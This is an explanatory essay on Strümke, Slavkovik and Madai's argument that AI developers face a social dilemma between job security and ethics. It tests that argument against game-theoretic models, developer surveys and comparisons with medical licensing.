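# "The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development": the argument of Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai

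## What does the paper say is wrong with AI development?

In *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, Inga Strümke, Marija Slavkovik and Vince Istvan Madai argue that the people companies employ to build AI systems often cannot act on an ethical concern without risking their jobs. They argue that this is partly why ethics guidelines for AI have achieved little. They want AI development to become a single licensed profession with a binding code of conduct, modelled on medicine. The article appeared online in *AI and Ethics* on 8 December 2021 and in the journal's 2022 volume.

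Strümke wrote a doctorate on machine learning in particle physics and in 2021 held posts at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the Simula research laboratory. A speaker's biography, Norway Summit's *Inga Strümke*, also lists earlier work on trustworthy AI and algorithm auditing at the consultancy PwC. According to the University of Bergen's *Research profile*, Slavkovik works there on machine ethics and on computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's judgements into one. Madai, who had studied medicine and medical ethics, researched medical AI at the Charité hospital in Berlin, according to Upgrade 100's *Vince Madai*.

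### Guidelines and the Google dismissals

Large technology companies had answered academic and public criticism by publishing principles for ethical AI, so many of them that Strümke and colleagues write of an "inflation" of such documents. Critics found the principles vague, mostly non-binding, and short on detail about how to carry them out. Some suspected *ethics washing*, which means publishing ethical principles to look responsible or avoid regulation, without changing conduct. Strümke and colleagues share this suspicion, but the defect most important to their argument is that the guidelines give the engineers who build a system no power to refuse and no means of holding the company to its principles.

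Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai cite the "late firings of accomplished AI ethics researchers" as a sign that executives can overrule guidelines. They name the researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, only in the reference list. The two had led Google's ethical AI team together. On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the dispute concerned a paper she had co-written on the risks of large language models, which Google's search engine already relied on. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff in an email that the paper fell short of the company's bar for publication, that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google accepted "her decision to resign". VentureBeat's *Google AI ethics co-lead Timnit Gebru says she was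 fired* quotes the email. Gebru said that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and that Google cut off her email before she got back. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

Mitchell's case is less clear. Google dismissed her on 19 February 2021, five weeks after locking her out of its network. Mitchell said the lockout followed her use of automated software to search emails for examples of discrimination against Gebru, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Google's statement, printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), instead cited "multiple violations of our code of conduct", including the removal of confidential documents and of other employees' private data. The paper's citation has a small flaw, because the article that Strümke and colleagues cite on Mitchell dates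 from 20 January 2021, before she was fired. That day Gebru tweeted that Mitchell was "not fired yet", a post that Fortune's *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (2021) reproduced. The paper is still right that Google fired Mitchell, which happened months before Strümke and colleagues submitted their manuscript.

The reported disputes over Gebru and Mitchell were not about an AI product that broke a written guideline. Gebru's was about the review and publication of research, and Mitchell's was about the handling of company data in the aftermath. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that executives overrule guidelines, and Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai warn against generalising from single cases. The Gebru case is better evidence of how far the freedom to speak depends on who pays the salary, which is also part of their argument. Four of the six co-authors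 of the disputed paper were Google researchers. Another co-author, Emily Bender, asked MIT Technology Review not to disclose their names, for fear of repercussions. Bender, who held a tenured chair at the University of Washington, spoke on the record and said the contrast showed the value of academic freedom.

Gebru and Mitchell were ethics specialists and did not build products, but Strümke and colleagues would deny that this difference from ordinary engineers matters. In response to other researchers' proposal to embed ethicists in development teams, they argue that an ethicist on the company's payroll faces the same choice as everyone else there.

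### What a social dilemma is

Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai call that choice a social dilemma, a term from game theory and economics for a situation in which each person does what is best for himself or herself and the group ends up worse off. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does: if the other stays silent, confessing means no prison instead of one year, and if the other confesses, it means five years instead of ten. Two suspects who reason this way both confess and serve five years each, although they would have served one year each if both had stayed silent.

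The tragedy of the commons applies the same logic to a larger group. Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and one more cow earns its owner 100 but does 300 of damage to the grazing. The ten share the damage equally, so the owner bears only 30 of it and gains 70 overall. Every herder has the same incentive, but if all ten add a cow, each earns 100, loses 300 and ends up 200 worse off. The sociologist Peter Kollock, whom Strümke and colleagues quote, described such cases as "situations in which individual rationality leads to collective irrationality".

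Strümke and colleagues found little earlier work that applied the idea of a social dilemma to AI. The one exception they cite is a set of experiments on self-driving cars by Jean-François Bonnefon and others, in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives but did not want to buy one. Strümke and colleagues class this as a tragedy of the commons. They say their own case fits neither that pattern nor any other familiar one, so they write a new definition.

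### The developer, the company and society

By that definition, a social dilemma exists when society would get its best outcome if everyone behaved in a certain way, but behaving that way would bring "such drawbacks for individuals that they refrain from the behaviour". This is wider than the textbook idea, in which the prisoners and the herders would each be better off if all of them cooperated. Under the new definition, it is enough that society would be better off, even if the individual gains nothing. The drawback also does not have to come from what other individuals do, as it does on the pasture. In the paper's main case, it comes from an employer.

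Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai describe three parties. Society's interest is ethical AI development, and the company's is profit and survival in its market. The developer's first interest is keeping the job, and the second is ethical AI development, since developers are members of society too. This ranking creates the dilemma, because a developer who cared only about the job would feel no conflict, and one who put ethics first would refuse unethical work. The three authors don't argue for this order of priorities, though it is a plausible guess about most people who depend on their wages.

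In this argument, "developer" always means an individual employee, whereas much writing on AI policy uses the word for the company. The distinction matters because market pressure reaches employees indirectly, through their managers' displeasure. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai cite a PwC estimate that AI could add 15.7 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, and infer that companies must compete to develop and deploy quickly. Ethical analysis takes time, and it sometimes shows that the company should not deploy the system at all. A company that slows down may lose ground to its rivals, which the authors see as a second social dilemma, between companies. Its managers therefore have a reason to discourage anyone who wants to slow it down.

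The article opens with an example in which a company is building a tool to guide hiring decisions. Partway through, the developers notice that the tool discriminates against minorities. They could correct this, but doing so may make the product perform worse. They do not have the authority to make that trade-off themselves, so they have to tell management. Management may respond with indifference or even threaten to replace them.

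The threat of replacement makes objecting expensive, and it also makes objecting look pointless because the replacement will presumably finish the tool as it is. A developer who resigns on principle loses a salary without helping the applicants whom the tool rejects. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai propose a licence that binds every possible replacement to the same code, which is aimed at the apparent pointlessness of objecting as much as at the expense.

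According to a footnote, the example is a generalisation from numerous occasions on which developers approached Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai at conferences. These developers thought their own work was unethical, and often asked whether they should risk their jobs over it. Strümke and her co-authors don't say how many such conversations they had or give details of any. The technical half of the example is easy to believe. A University of Bergen article on Slavkovik's research describes how Amazon tried to automate the assessment of CVs, fed its system information about successful past employees, and got a tool that chose only men. But the argument depends on the other half, how managers treat the employee who reports the fault, and the Amazon case provides no evidence about that.

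### Who should decide what is ethical

Strümke and colleagues also call the developer's position "reminiscent" of the principal-agent problem in economics. This problem arises when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, to act for them, but the agent has their own interests and often knows more about the work. For example, a salaried manager may spend shareholders' money on comfortable offices. In AI development, the company is the principal and the developer is the agent, and the two want different things.

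Economists usually take the principal's side and ask how to make the agent serve the principal better, with bonuses, closer supervision or the prospect of dismissal. In the hiring example, however, the public would benefit if the developer served the company less faithfully. These measures would therefore make matters worse, because a developer whose pay and prospects depend entirely on the company's goals has even less reason to report that the tool discriminates.

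Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai hold that all the groups with a stake in a system should agree on what is ethical, rather than leaving the final say to developers. They describe this view as a consensus, but hardly anyone specifies how the groups are to reach agreement, which is hard to do. Without such a procedure, whoever writes the code ends up deciding. Developers become "judge and jury" on matters for which they have no training, in a field where the ethical questions are often new and the effects difficult to foresee. Training alone would not solve the problem, since a developer who reaches the right answer may still lack the standing in the company to act on it.

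This caution is sensible, given what Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai count as unethical AI. Their examples include discriminatory software, mass surveillance, news feeds that foster extremism, and autonomous weapons. Few people defend a hiring tool that discriminates by accident, but many people and elected governments defend weapons programmes, and a developer's refusal to work on one is a political judgement as well as a moral one. So developers need a standard other than private conscience, and for the authors that standard is a professional code.

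### Cautious claims and strong ones

The authors submitted the manuscript on 21 July 2021, and the journal accepted it on 12 November. A preprint that Strümke and colleagues marked as accepted for publication matches the journal article almost word for word. In both, the authors hedge some claims carefully and others hardly at all.

In the abstract, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai claim only that the developers' dilemma is "a possible underlying cause" of the spread of unethical AI. They argue that law cannot solve the problem alone because it moves more slowly than the technology, and because banning everything open to misuse would hold back progress and hurt small firms more than large ones. But they say they do not oppose regulation, and they call it "a necessary component" of any solution.

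In the related-work section, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai cite an observation by Jan Gogoll and others that developers often regard ethics as somebody else's problem, and interpret this attitude as a symptom of the dilemma that the developers "do not necessarily recognise as such". They may be right, but then a developer who worries about losing the job and one who has never thought about the matter both count as evidence for the dilemma, and it is difficult to say what evidence would count against it.

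In their section on limitations, Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai write that the best course remains uncertain because nobody can test a policy on whole societies in a randomised trial. They also acknowledge that professional codes may matter less than they believe, and that turning AI development into a profession may not have the effect they hope for.

Elsewhere the authors express no such doubts. They describe a unified profession as "the only realistic way" to ensure that AI development serves society, and write that it "will remove" the dilemma. In the conclusion they grant that removing the dilemma would not solve every problem of AI ethics, but insist that it is necessary. This is hard to reconcile with the word "possible" in the abstract. If the dilemma is only a possible cause of unethical AI, removing it is only possibly necessary, and the authors would first have to show that the dilemma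 exists in the companies that build these systems.

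## Do AI developers really face this dilemma?

Strümke and colleagues describe the developer's dilemma without a formal model. An invented numerical example shows that the situation can take several forms, one of which is not a social dilemma in the usual sense.

### A game for two developers

Suppose two developers are building a harmful system, and either could finish it alone. Each values the job at 10, and each would gain 4, as a member of society, if the company dropped the system. If both comply, each gets 10. If only one refuses, the company fires that developer, who gets 0, and the other finishes the system and gets 10. If both refuse and the company cannot replace them, it has to drop the system and keep them on, so each gets 14. The table shows one developer's payoffs.

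| | The other complies | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 10 | 10 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 14 |

Economists call this an assurance game. Each developer does best by refusing if the other refuses, and by not refusing if the other does not, but both would prefer to refuse together. With these numbers, a developer does better on average by refusing only if the chance that the other will also refuse is above 10/14, or about 71%. Two colleagues who trust each other and talk before they see the manager might well be that sure of each other.

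Refusal is much less likely to succeed in a larger team. In a team of ten where any one member could finish the system alone, a refusal succeeds only if the other nine also refuse. If each of them independently has a 90% chance of refusing, all nine will refuse only 39% of the time. For refusal to be worth the risk, each would have to be about 96% likely to refuse. This supports Strümke and colleagues' emphasis on replacement.

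Suppose the company in the two-developer game pays a bonus of 6 to anyone who takes over a refuser's work. A developer who steps in then gets 16, more than the 14 each gets if both refuse. Complying is now the better choice whatever the other does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both comply and get 10 each, although each could have had 14. Talking beforehand no longer helps much, since each developer gains by breaking a promise to refuse.

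In a third version there is no bonus, and if both developers refuse, the company drops the system but dismisses them. Each then gets only the 4 they gain as a member of society, instead of the 10 from complying. If a thousand other people also gain 4 each, their total gain is 4,000, far more than the 12 the two developers lose between them. This is a social dilemma by the paper's definition but not by Kollock's narrower one, because the two developers would be worse off if both refused. They have judged their own interests correctly, but those interests conflict with the public's. A developer working alone could have the same conflict.

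Strümke and colleagues do not distinguish between these cases, although they call for different remedies. In the assurance game, developers need a reason to trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also need a way to penalise anyone who steps in to do the work others refuse. If the company will dismiss them even when they all refuse, they need protection from the company, which solidarity alone cannot provide.

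### The dilemma between companies

Strümke and colleagues claim that the company-level dilemma, in which a company that slows down loses ground to its rivals, "can only be removed by solving it at the lowest level", among developers. They reason that if no company can find people willing to do unethical work, no company has to compete with a rival that does it.

That would work, but other solutions might work too. A law that bound every company in the market equally would also remove the advantage of cutting corners. Strümke and colleagues reply that companies would search such rules for loopholes and that there would always be grey areas. But a professional code has grey areas too, and developers who depend on the company for their pay may interpret it leniently. Strümke and colleagues trace the pressure on developers to competition between companies, so easing that competition should also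 ease the pressure. And for developers to solve the problem themselves, nearly every capable developer in the market would have to refuse, which is the ten-person problem on a much larger scale.

Other researchers had already studied cooperation in AI development as a social dilemma. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, built a model to find out when people would follow ethics guidelines that nobody enforces. Its players are 100 AI researchers in groups that represent laboratories or university departments. Each researcher starts with 1 unit and either gives up *c* of it to follow the guideline or ignores the guideline. If enough members of a group follow it, the group succeeds and nobody loses anything further. If too few do, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of their starting amount with probability *r*. In a successful group, those who followed the guideline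 end up with 1 − *c* and the others with 1. In a failed group, the expected amounts are 1 − *rm* − *c* and 1 − *rm*.

Within the same group, a member who ignores the guideline therefore always gets *c* more than one who follows it. A member gains by following it only if the group would fail without their contribution and succeed with it. Suppose a group of four needs two followers, *c* is 0.1 and *rm* is 0.5. If exactly one of the other three follows the guideline, the fourth member gets 0.9 by following it too and 0.5 by ignoring it. In every other case, following it lowers their payoff by 0.1.

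In the simulation, researchers tend to copy those who are doing better, with a little random switching. LaCroix and Mohseni varied the cost of following the guideline, the size of the groups from 1 to 20, the share of followers needed, and the perceived risk and size of the loss. Cooperation was more likely when the cost was low, the groups were small and the perceived danger of failure was high, though even a low cost did not guarantee it. Group size had a surprisingly large effect. One researcher's choice often decides the outcome in a small group but almost never in a very large one, where those who ignore the guideline save the cost and usually lose nothing.

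LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that guidelines should start with small, independent groups that people are free to join. This fits poorly with the plan for one unified profession, although a licence would add a penalty for ignoring the guideline, which their model does not include. They also apply their conclusions to the member states of UNESCO, which was then preparing a recommendation on AI ethics, so they evidently do not think cooperation has to begin with individual developers. They present their results as tentative hypotheses that need testing against evidence.

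In a 2019 paper on cooperation in responsible AI development, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had treated the temptation to neglect safety as a collective action problem between competing companies. They argued that companies cooperate more readily when they trust one another to cooperate and when a company that cooperates alone loses little, conditions that do not depend on developers refusing to work.

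Both papers were circulating before Strümke and colleagues wrote that the social dilemma had been "little discussed" in AI outside the case of self-driving cars. The remark is more accurate about their narrower subject, the conflict between a developer and an employer, which neither paper examines.

### Threats and replacements

A game can show what follows from a threat of dismissal, but not how often employers make such threats. Strümke and colleagues' only evidence on this comes from their conversations at conferences and a few public cases, such as the Google dismissals. Several later studies asked developers directly.

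The closest match to the paper's hiring-tool example comes from Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*. Between May and August 2022 they surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns over software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. One consultant was told to round down the GPS coordinates of properties in a program that decided who could get insurance. This would have wrongly excluded some people, so he suggested that the program flag borderline cases for a further check. The client told him she did not care. His manager threatened to fire him if he did not do the work, and he quit.

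Money and immigration status strongly affected what people in the study felt able to do. Engineers with savings or without dependants found it easier to object. One interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose their job and cannot quickly find another. Even an interviewee whose contract prevented dismissal heard from a director that their career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

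The evidence on whether developers who refuse work are replaced is mixed. One respondent who turned down a contract saw the company hire someone else, and wondered whether it would have been better to accept and do the job badly. But another interviewee heard that the client had cancelled the project after he resigned, and a third thought his departure had probably ended a project because nobody else there could do the work. A developer of hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk with a rushed update. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update.

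Much depended on what the developer wanted changed. When one engineer reported an error in a simulation of construction cranes, the company welcomed the report and investigated. But an employee of a payday lender thought it pointless to object to the business model, since that meant asking the founders to close the company. The hiring tool falls between these cases, because the company could fix it, but doing so would make it perform somewhat worse.

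Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, and they say their results cannot show how common any concern is. Many of their participants also worked on software other than AI.

Tricia Griffin, a researcher at Maastricht University, interviewed 40 AI developers from several continents between February and October 2022. In *AI's moral architects*, she argues that it suits companies to treat developers as "code monkeys", replaceable workers who do not ask awkward questions. Yet many of her interviewees had more power than this suggests. She asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project, or withdraw part of a system from use, to investigate possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only raise the matter with a manager, and seven said no. Seven interviewees also knew of developers who had stopped a project on ethical grounds. The developers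 in Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai's hiring example have no such authority.

Four of the 40 described situations in which they knew what was right but could not do it. Three of them left the team or the company, and said they had nowhere to go for help and that whistleblowing was not a realistic option. The fourth stayed, and expected that any developer who broke the company's rules to report a problem would have trouble finding another job.

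Reading this as a rate of 10% would be a mistake. Griffin asked whether developers had recently been unsure what the ethical choice was, which could easily miss someone who had been sure and kept quiet. Fear of reprisals also makes developers reluctant to take part in such research, so she promised anonymity and held most of the interviews outside working hours. Even so, the most frightened developers probably never replied. Of the 40 she interviewed, 22 had doctorates, which may have given them more bargaining power than most developers.

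Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues (2022) addressed the conflict between companies and employees more directly in *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'*, for which they held three workshops with 19 AI developers and other practitioners. They listed unequal power, mistrust and a lack of transparency among the sources of tension, and recommended ombudsmen, outside audits and trustworthy organisations that whistleblowers can turn to. A sample of 19 cannot show how common the conflict is. When Ryan and colleagues searched the literature in August 2021, they found 17 relevant articles among more than 700 results, and most of the 17 dealt with organisations rather than the people who work in them. This helps to explain why Strümke and colleagues had so little evidence to draw on.

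A larger and more recent survey covers software developers in general. In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) analysed answers collected in mid-2024 from 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley. About 80% of both liberals and conservatives reported ethical dilemmas at work, and many developers had felt pressure to act against their values. Most (81%) said the personal beliefs of the founder or chief executive shaped the company's products "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

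According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of the same 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. This second figure is weaker support for the paper than it appears, because it doesn't show why developers would comply. A developer who fears dismissal and one who thinks the surveillance justified would give the same answer.

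How much dismissal harms a developer also depends on the job market. One of the engineers whom Widder and colleagues interviewed recalled that even after the financial crash of 2008, every developer he knew who lost a job had a new one within a week or two. In 2026 Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that developers were asking themselves whether they could find another job at all. If a dismissed developer in the two-developer game soon finds a job worth 8, refusing alone is still a loss, but refusing is worth the risk once the chance that the colleague will also refuse is above one in three, rather than above 71%. Strümke and colleagues write that developers "cannot possibly" carry the burden of refusing, yet in their conclusion they mention outstanding professionals who can choose among several employers, for whom the dilemma may be quite mild.

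### Other reasons for silence

Developers may also say nothing because they don't know what is right. Griffin asked 37 developers about this, and 27 had been unsure at some point in the previous five years. One worked for a company that wanted its product to perform equally well for people of all races but had not collected data on race. The developer could have inferred race from other information, but that raises ethical problems too, and job security would not have settled whether to do it. Eleven of the 40 had received no ethics training, and only one had taken a whole university course on the subject. When unsure, they mostly turned to colleagues or a manager, and nobody mentioned consulting an ethics code.

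Others had no time. One data scientist told Griffin that people asked whether a product was legal and then raced to finish it. A roboticist said that getting anything to work took up most of their attention. Lack of time is closer to the paper's account than lack of training is, because employers set the deadlines, but a developer who could not be fired would still have to meet them.

Some AI practitioners also believe that ethics is somebody else's job. Ryan and colleagues summarise interviews that Orr and Davis conducted with 21 practitioners in companies, government and universities. These practitioners first checked whether their work was legal. Many put ethics second, and some called it nice to have but unnecessary for their job. They tended to let policymakers and organisations decide what was ethical. Similarly, 17 of Griffin's 40 interviewees considered their occupation neither ethical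 nor unethical.

Strümke and colleagues believe this attitude is a symptom of the dilemma. If so, it should be less common among developers who have secure jobs or could easily find new ones, and a survey could check that. *Excuses, Excuses*, also based on interview studies, gives a more favourable picture of developers. It concludes that they feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but lack a community that would examine their choices and often work in places that make it hard to act on them.

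High pay can keep people quiet as well. Duca thought that most developers stay because their jobs are stable and well paid, and told IT Brew that if you earn seven figures, you will "turn your head to a lot of things". The paper's definition covers these developers, since giving up such a salary is a drawback. It also covers an engineer on a visa who may have to leave the country after losing a job. But the claim that developers cannot be expected to refuse is much more convincing for that engineer than for someone who would only have to live on less.

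## Would a licensed profession of AI developers solve the problem?

Strümke and colleagues want AI development to become a single profession modelled on medicine. Anyone who develops a medium- or high-risk AI system would need a licence. A national organisation in each country would keep a register of employed AI developers, and its members would write and update the professional code. A developer who broke the code could lose the licence, and with it the right to develop such systems for any employer.

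The idea of sorting systems by risk comes from the AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. That draft classed hiring tools as high-risk, so the developers in the paper's opening example would need a licence. But it had no "medium" category, and it exempted systems built exclusively for military purposes. A licensing requirement that followed the draft closely would not cover autonomous weapons, which Strümke and colleagues count among the unethical uses of AI.

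Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai write that the first step is to agree on core values that apply to every AI developer in any context. Governments would then set up national certification, drawing on their experience with doctors. Legislation would create the conditions for the code without influencing its content.

The paper objects to making developers "judge and jury" on ethical questions, but under its proposal developers would collectively write the rules, and most of them would work for the companies that the rules are supposed to restrain. Strümke and colleagues worry that large technology companies might "support" competing professional bodies and shape their codes. A single body would end the competition between codes, but companies could still influence that body through their employees. The paper does not discuss a partial solution from medicine, where half the members of the council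 that governs Britain's medical regulator are not doctors.

A figure in the paper shows what Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai hope to achieve. In the first half, the developer has to choose between society's need for ethical conduct and the employer's need to develop products. In the second half, after the profession has adopted its code, society and the employer handle the conflict together as a trade-off, "using established methods". The paper does not name these methods, and its authors complain elsewhere that hardly anyone has specified how the groups with a stake in an AI system should reach agreement. The figure therefore assumes a solution to a problem that they consider unsolved.

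### Codes and laws

Strümke and colleagues consider law alone too slow and too blunt. Laws tend to come after the harm or, worse, after a bad practice has become customary, and banning everything open to misuse would also stop useful work. This leaves a "blind spot" in the law, where the public has to trust companies to behave well and, if they don't, individual developers have to object. A profession can revise its code of conduct as the technology changes.

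The July 2021 preprint, *The social dilemma in AI development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021), called the developers' dilemma "a main underlying cause" of unethical AI, while the journal version calls it "a possible underlying cause". The preprint also lacked the journal version's assurance that the authors do not argue against regulation.

The licence requires legislation, because a professional association can expel members but only a law can stop them from working as AI developers. The proposal would have to go through the slow legislative process once, after which the professional code could change without new legislation. Legislators could get much of the same flexibility by passing a general law and letting a regulator update the detailed rules.

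Medicine's history doesn't clearly show that professional codes work faster than laws. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, recounts how American research ethics changed after the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Medical codes existed throughout the study, but the reforms that followed it included a law, the National Research Act of 1974.

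### What a penalty does to the game

The licence is supposed to protect a developer who refuses unethical work, because the employer would know that every possible replacement follows the same code. The two-developer game with the bonus shows when this would work. A developer who takes over a refuser's work gets 16, and each gets 14 if both refuse. Suppose that a developer who does the unethical work also faces an expected penalty, *s*, for breaking the code.

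| | The other complies | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 10 − *s* | 16 − *s* |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 14 |

If *s* is below 2, complying is still better whatever the colleague does. If *s* is between 2 and 10, refusing is better only if the colleague also refuses, because 14 is more than 16 − *s* but 0 is less than 10 − *s*. The prisoner's dilemma has then become an assurance game, in which a developer needs to be confident that the colleague will refuse too. With a penalty of 6, refusing has the higher expected payoff if the chance of this is above one half. If *s* is above 10, refusing is better whatever the colleague does, since even the 0 that a lone refuser gets is more than 10 − *s*.

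The expected penalty, *s*, is the harm to a developer of losing the licence multiplied by the chance of losing it. If that harm is 40, or four times the value of the present job, the chance has to be above 5% for *s* to exceed 2, and above 25% for it to exceed 10. A severe punishment would therefore change little if the profession hardly ever imposed it.

Research on existing codes supports the same conclusion. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which simply having a code made no detectable difference to how unethically people behaved. Codes helped only where the organisation enforced them and made them part of its culture. The two largest computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, have codes but can punish members only by expelling them, which does not prevent anyone from working. On this point the evidence favours a licence over voluntary alternatives such as the "Hippocratic oath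 for technologists" that Strümke and colleagues mention, whose signatories receive a digital badge for their online profiles.

However, a penalty makes complying worse without making refusal any safer, because a developer who refuses alone still gets 0. If the company would dismiss both developers even when they refuse together, a penalty above 12 leads both to refuse, since 16 − *s* is then less than 4, and each ends up with 4 instead of the 10 they had before the licence existed. That may be good for the public, but it hardly "protect[s] the individual developer in an unprecedented manner", as Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai promise. Developers are protected only if the company realises that dismissing them will not get the system built, and stops threatening to do so.

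### When the employer can go elsewhere

All of this assumes that the company has to hire from the register. If it can use someone outside the system, two developers who refuse will both lose their jobs, and the company will build the product anyway. Each developer gets 0 instead of 14. A large enough penalty (above 16 if the bonus is still on offer) would still make them refuse, but they would be worse off than before the licence and the public would be no safer.

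A company could move the work to a country that does not require a licence. Strümke and colleagues want international institutions as contact points for governments and companies, but the registers and certification they propose are national. A company can also use the work of people who do not know what it is building. A hiring tool may rely on free software, purchased data and a general-purpose model from another firm, none of which is unethical in itself.

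Companies could also get round the licence by using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The 2021 paper does not consider this possibility. Agents now write much of the code at the leading AI companies, and an agent has no licence to lose. A person still has to give the agent its instructions, and the law could require that person to be licensed. But a project that once needed ten programmers, any of whom might have objected, may now need only one or two who are willing.

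A law could close most of these gaps by requiring a licensed developer to approve every high-risk system before a company sells or uses it in the country, regardless of who built it or where. But the company would need only one developer to approve the system. If it could ask 100 licensed developers, each with an independent 2% chance of approving a harmful system, the chance that at least one would approve it would be about 87%. The law would also have to bind companies, and Strümke and colleagues expect companies to look for loopholes in such rules.

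### Are doctors safe when they refuse?

Strümke and colleagues write that the ethos of medicine lets its members refuse unethical behaviour "without the fear of repercussions". They cite no source for this. In a footnote, they concede that the system is not foolproof, but add that medicine's codes are "arguably" the ones that best protect their professionals in a field of such importance to society.

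Several well-known cases contradict the claim. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s, the anaesthetist Stephen Bolsin raised the alarm about the number of babies dying after heart surgery. A public inquiry later confirmed that the death rate had been too high. By then Bolsin had moved to Australia because, he said, he could not find another post in Britain. In Texas in 2009, two nurses, Anne Mitchell and Vickilyn Galle, reported a doctor to the state medical board. Their hospital fired them, and prosecutors charged both with misuse of official information. Prosecutors dropped the case against Galle before trial, and a jury acquitted Mitchell in 2010. For his 2015 review of whistleblowing in England's National Health Service, *Freedom to Speak Up*, Robert Francis heard from many more staff who had suffered after raising concerns.

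These people had reported what others were doing, but the paper's claim is about refusing to do something oneself. American executions are a closer test, because the American Medical Association's code forbids doctors to take part in them. In February 2006 two anaesthetists withdrew hours before an execution in California. A court had required a licensed medical professional, and the state postponed the execution when the prison could not find a replacement. This is how Strümke and colleagues expect a code to work, though the anaesthetists did not depend on the prison for their living.

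Elsewhere the same code has done very little to stop executions. Other states have continued them with the help of paramedics, technicians and some willing doctors, and several have shielded those doctors from discipline by their medical boards. In terms of the game, the states used people from outside the profession and reduced the penalty for doctors who took part to almost nothing. The refusal in California succeeded because a court had ruled out substitutes without a medical licence.

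### How AI development differs from medicine

Two years before the paper appeared, Mittelstadt identified four differences between AI development and medicine to explain why ethical principles might achieve less in AI than they had in medicine. These differences also affect the case for a licence.

Doctors and patients both want the patient to be healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI developer at a private company has no equivalent of a patient. In the paper's example, the hiring tool's customer is the firm that wants to fill a vacancy, not the applicants the tool rejects.

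Medicine also has a long professional history, with detailed accounts of what makes a good doctor, whereas AI developers come from many disciplines and their systems may serve almost any purpose, from policing to insurance. Medicine has developed ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and policies based on earlier cases, but AI development has few methods proven outside universities. Malpractice law and licensing boards hold doctors to account, while AI developers face little similar accountability apart from areas such as data protection.

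A licence would directly address the lack of accountability, and a licensing body that published its decisions could slowly build up precedents and a professional tradition. It would be harder to give developers an equivalent of a doctor's duty to patients. A licence does not by itself give developers a duty to the people their systems affect, so a law or the professional code would have to create one. A developer's duty to job applicants, for example, would often conflict with the interests of the company that pays the developer.

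Mittelstadt also observes that large teams build AI systems and that a fault can rarely be traced to one member. Developers may never learn how their choices affected people. Under these conditions, a disciplinary panel would have trouble proving misconduct, which lowers the expected penalty.

Mittelstadt still proposed licensing, starting with developers of high-risk systems and of public-sector systems such as facial recognition for the police. He called it a "regulatory oddity" that societies license professions that serve the public but not the people who build systems to replace professional judgement. Strümke and colleagues cite him on the difficulty of defining an AI professional, but do not mention that he had already proposed a licence. He had also noted that developers who put the public first often face "a high personal cost", which is the core of the dilemma Strümke and colleagues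 describe.

Along with the licence, he recommended that AI ethics deal with the conduct and business models of organisations as well as with individuals, because developers "will always be constrained by the institutions that employ them". Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai do not adopt this recommendation.

### What a code can tell a developer

A developer can refuse to break a code only if it is clear what the code forbids. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues argue in *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) that codes for software engineers are rarely this clear. The codes list values that almost everyone accepts, such as privacy and transparency, but do not rank them for particular cases. Past a certain point, more of one value means less of another, and a developer cannot tell from a list which trade-off is right. An app that tracks people's location may reasonably give up a lot of privacy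 to catch doping among professional athletes, but not to help holidaymakers find their way.

Gogoll and colleagues think this vagueness encourages engineers to pick whichever value is easiest to satisfy, consider ethics only when the product is finished, or go by gut feeling. They also cite an experiment in which telling participants to consider the ACM's code had no observable effect on their decisions.

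The hiring tool has the same difficulty. A code that requires fairness does not settle whether the tool should shortlist an equal share of each group or predict performance equally well for each. One developer might be dismissed for refusing to release the tool, and a replacement might sincerely believe that the code allows it. Strümke and colleagues consider it "highly unlikely" that another member of the profession would do work that violates the code. That is plausible for flagrant violations, but much less plausible when competent people disagree about whether the work violates the code.

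Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai largely avoid this objection in their reply to Gogoll and colleagues. They summarise it, then discuss the separate observation that developers regard ethics as someone else's problem. As they argue elsewhere, a single code would end the confusion that dozens of guidelines cause, but its values could still conflict.

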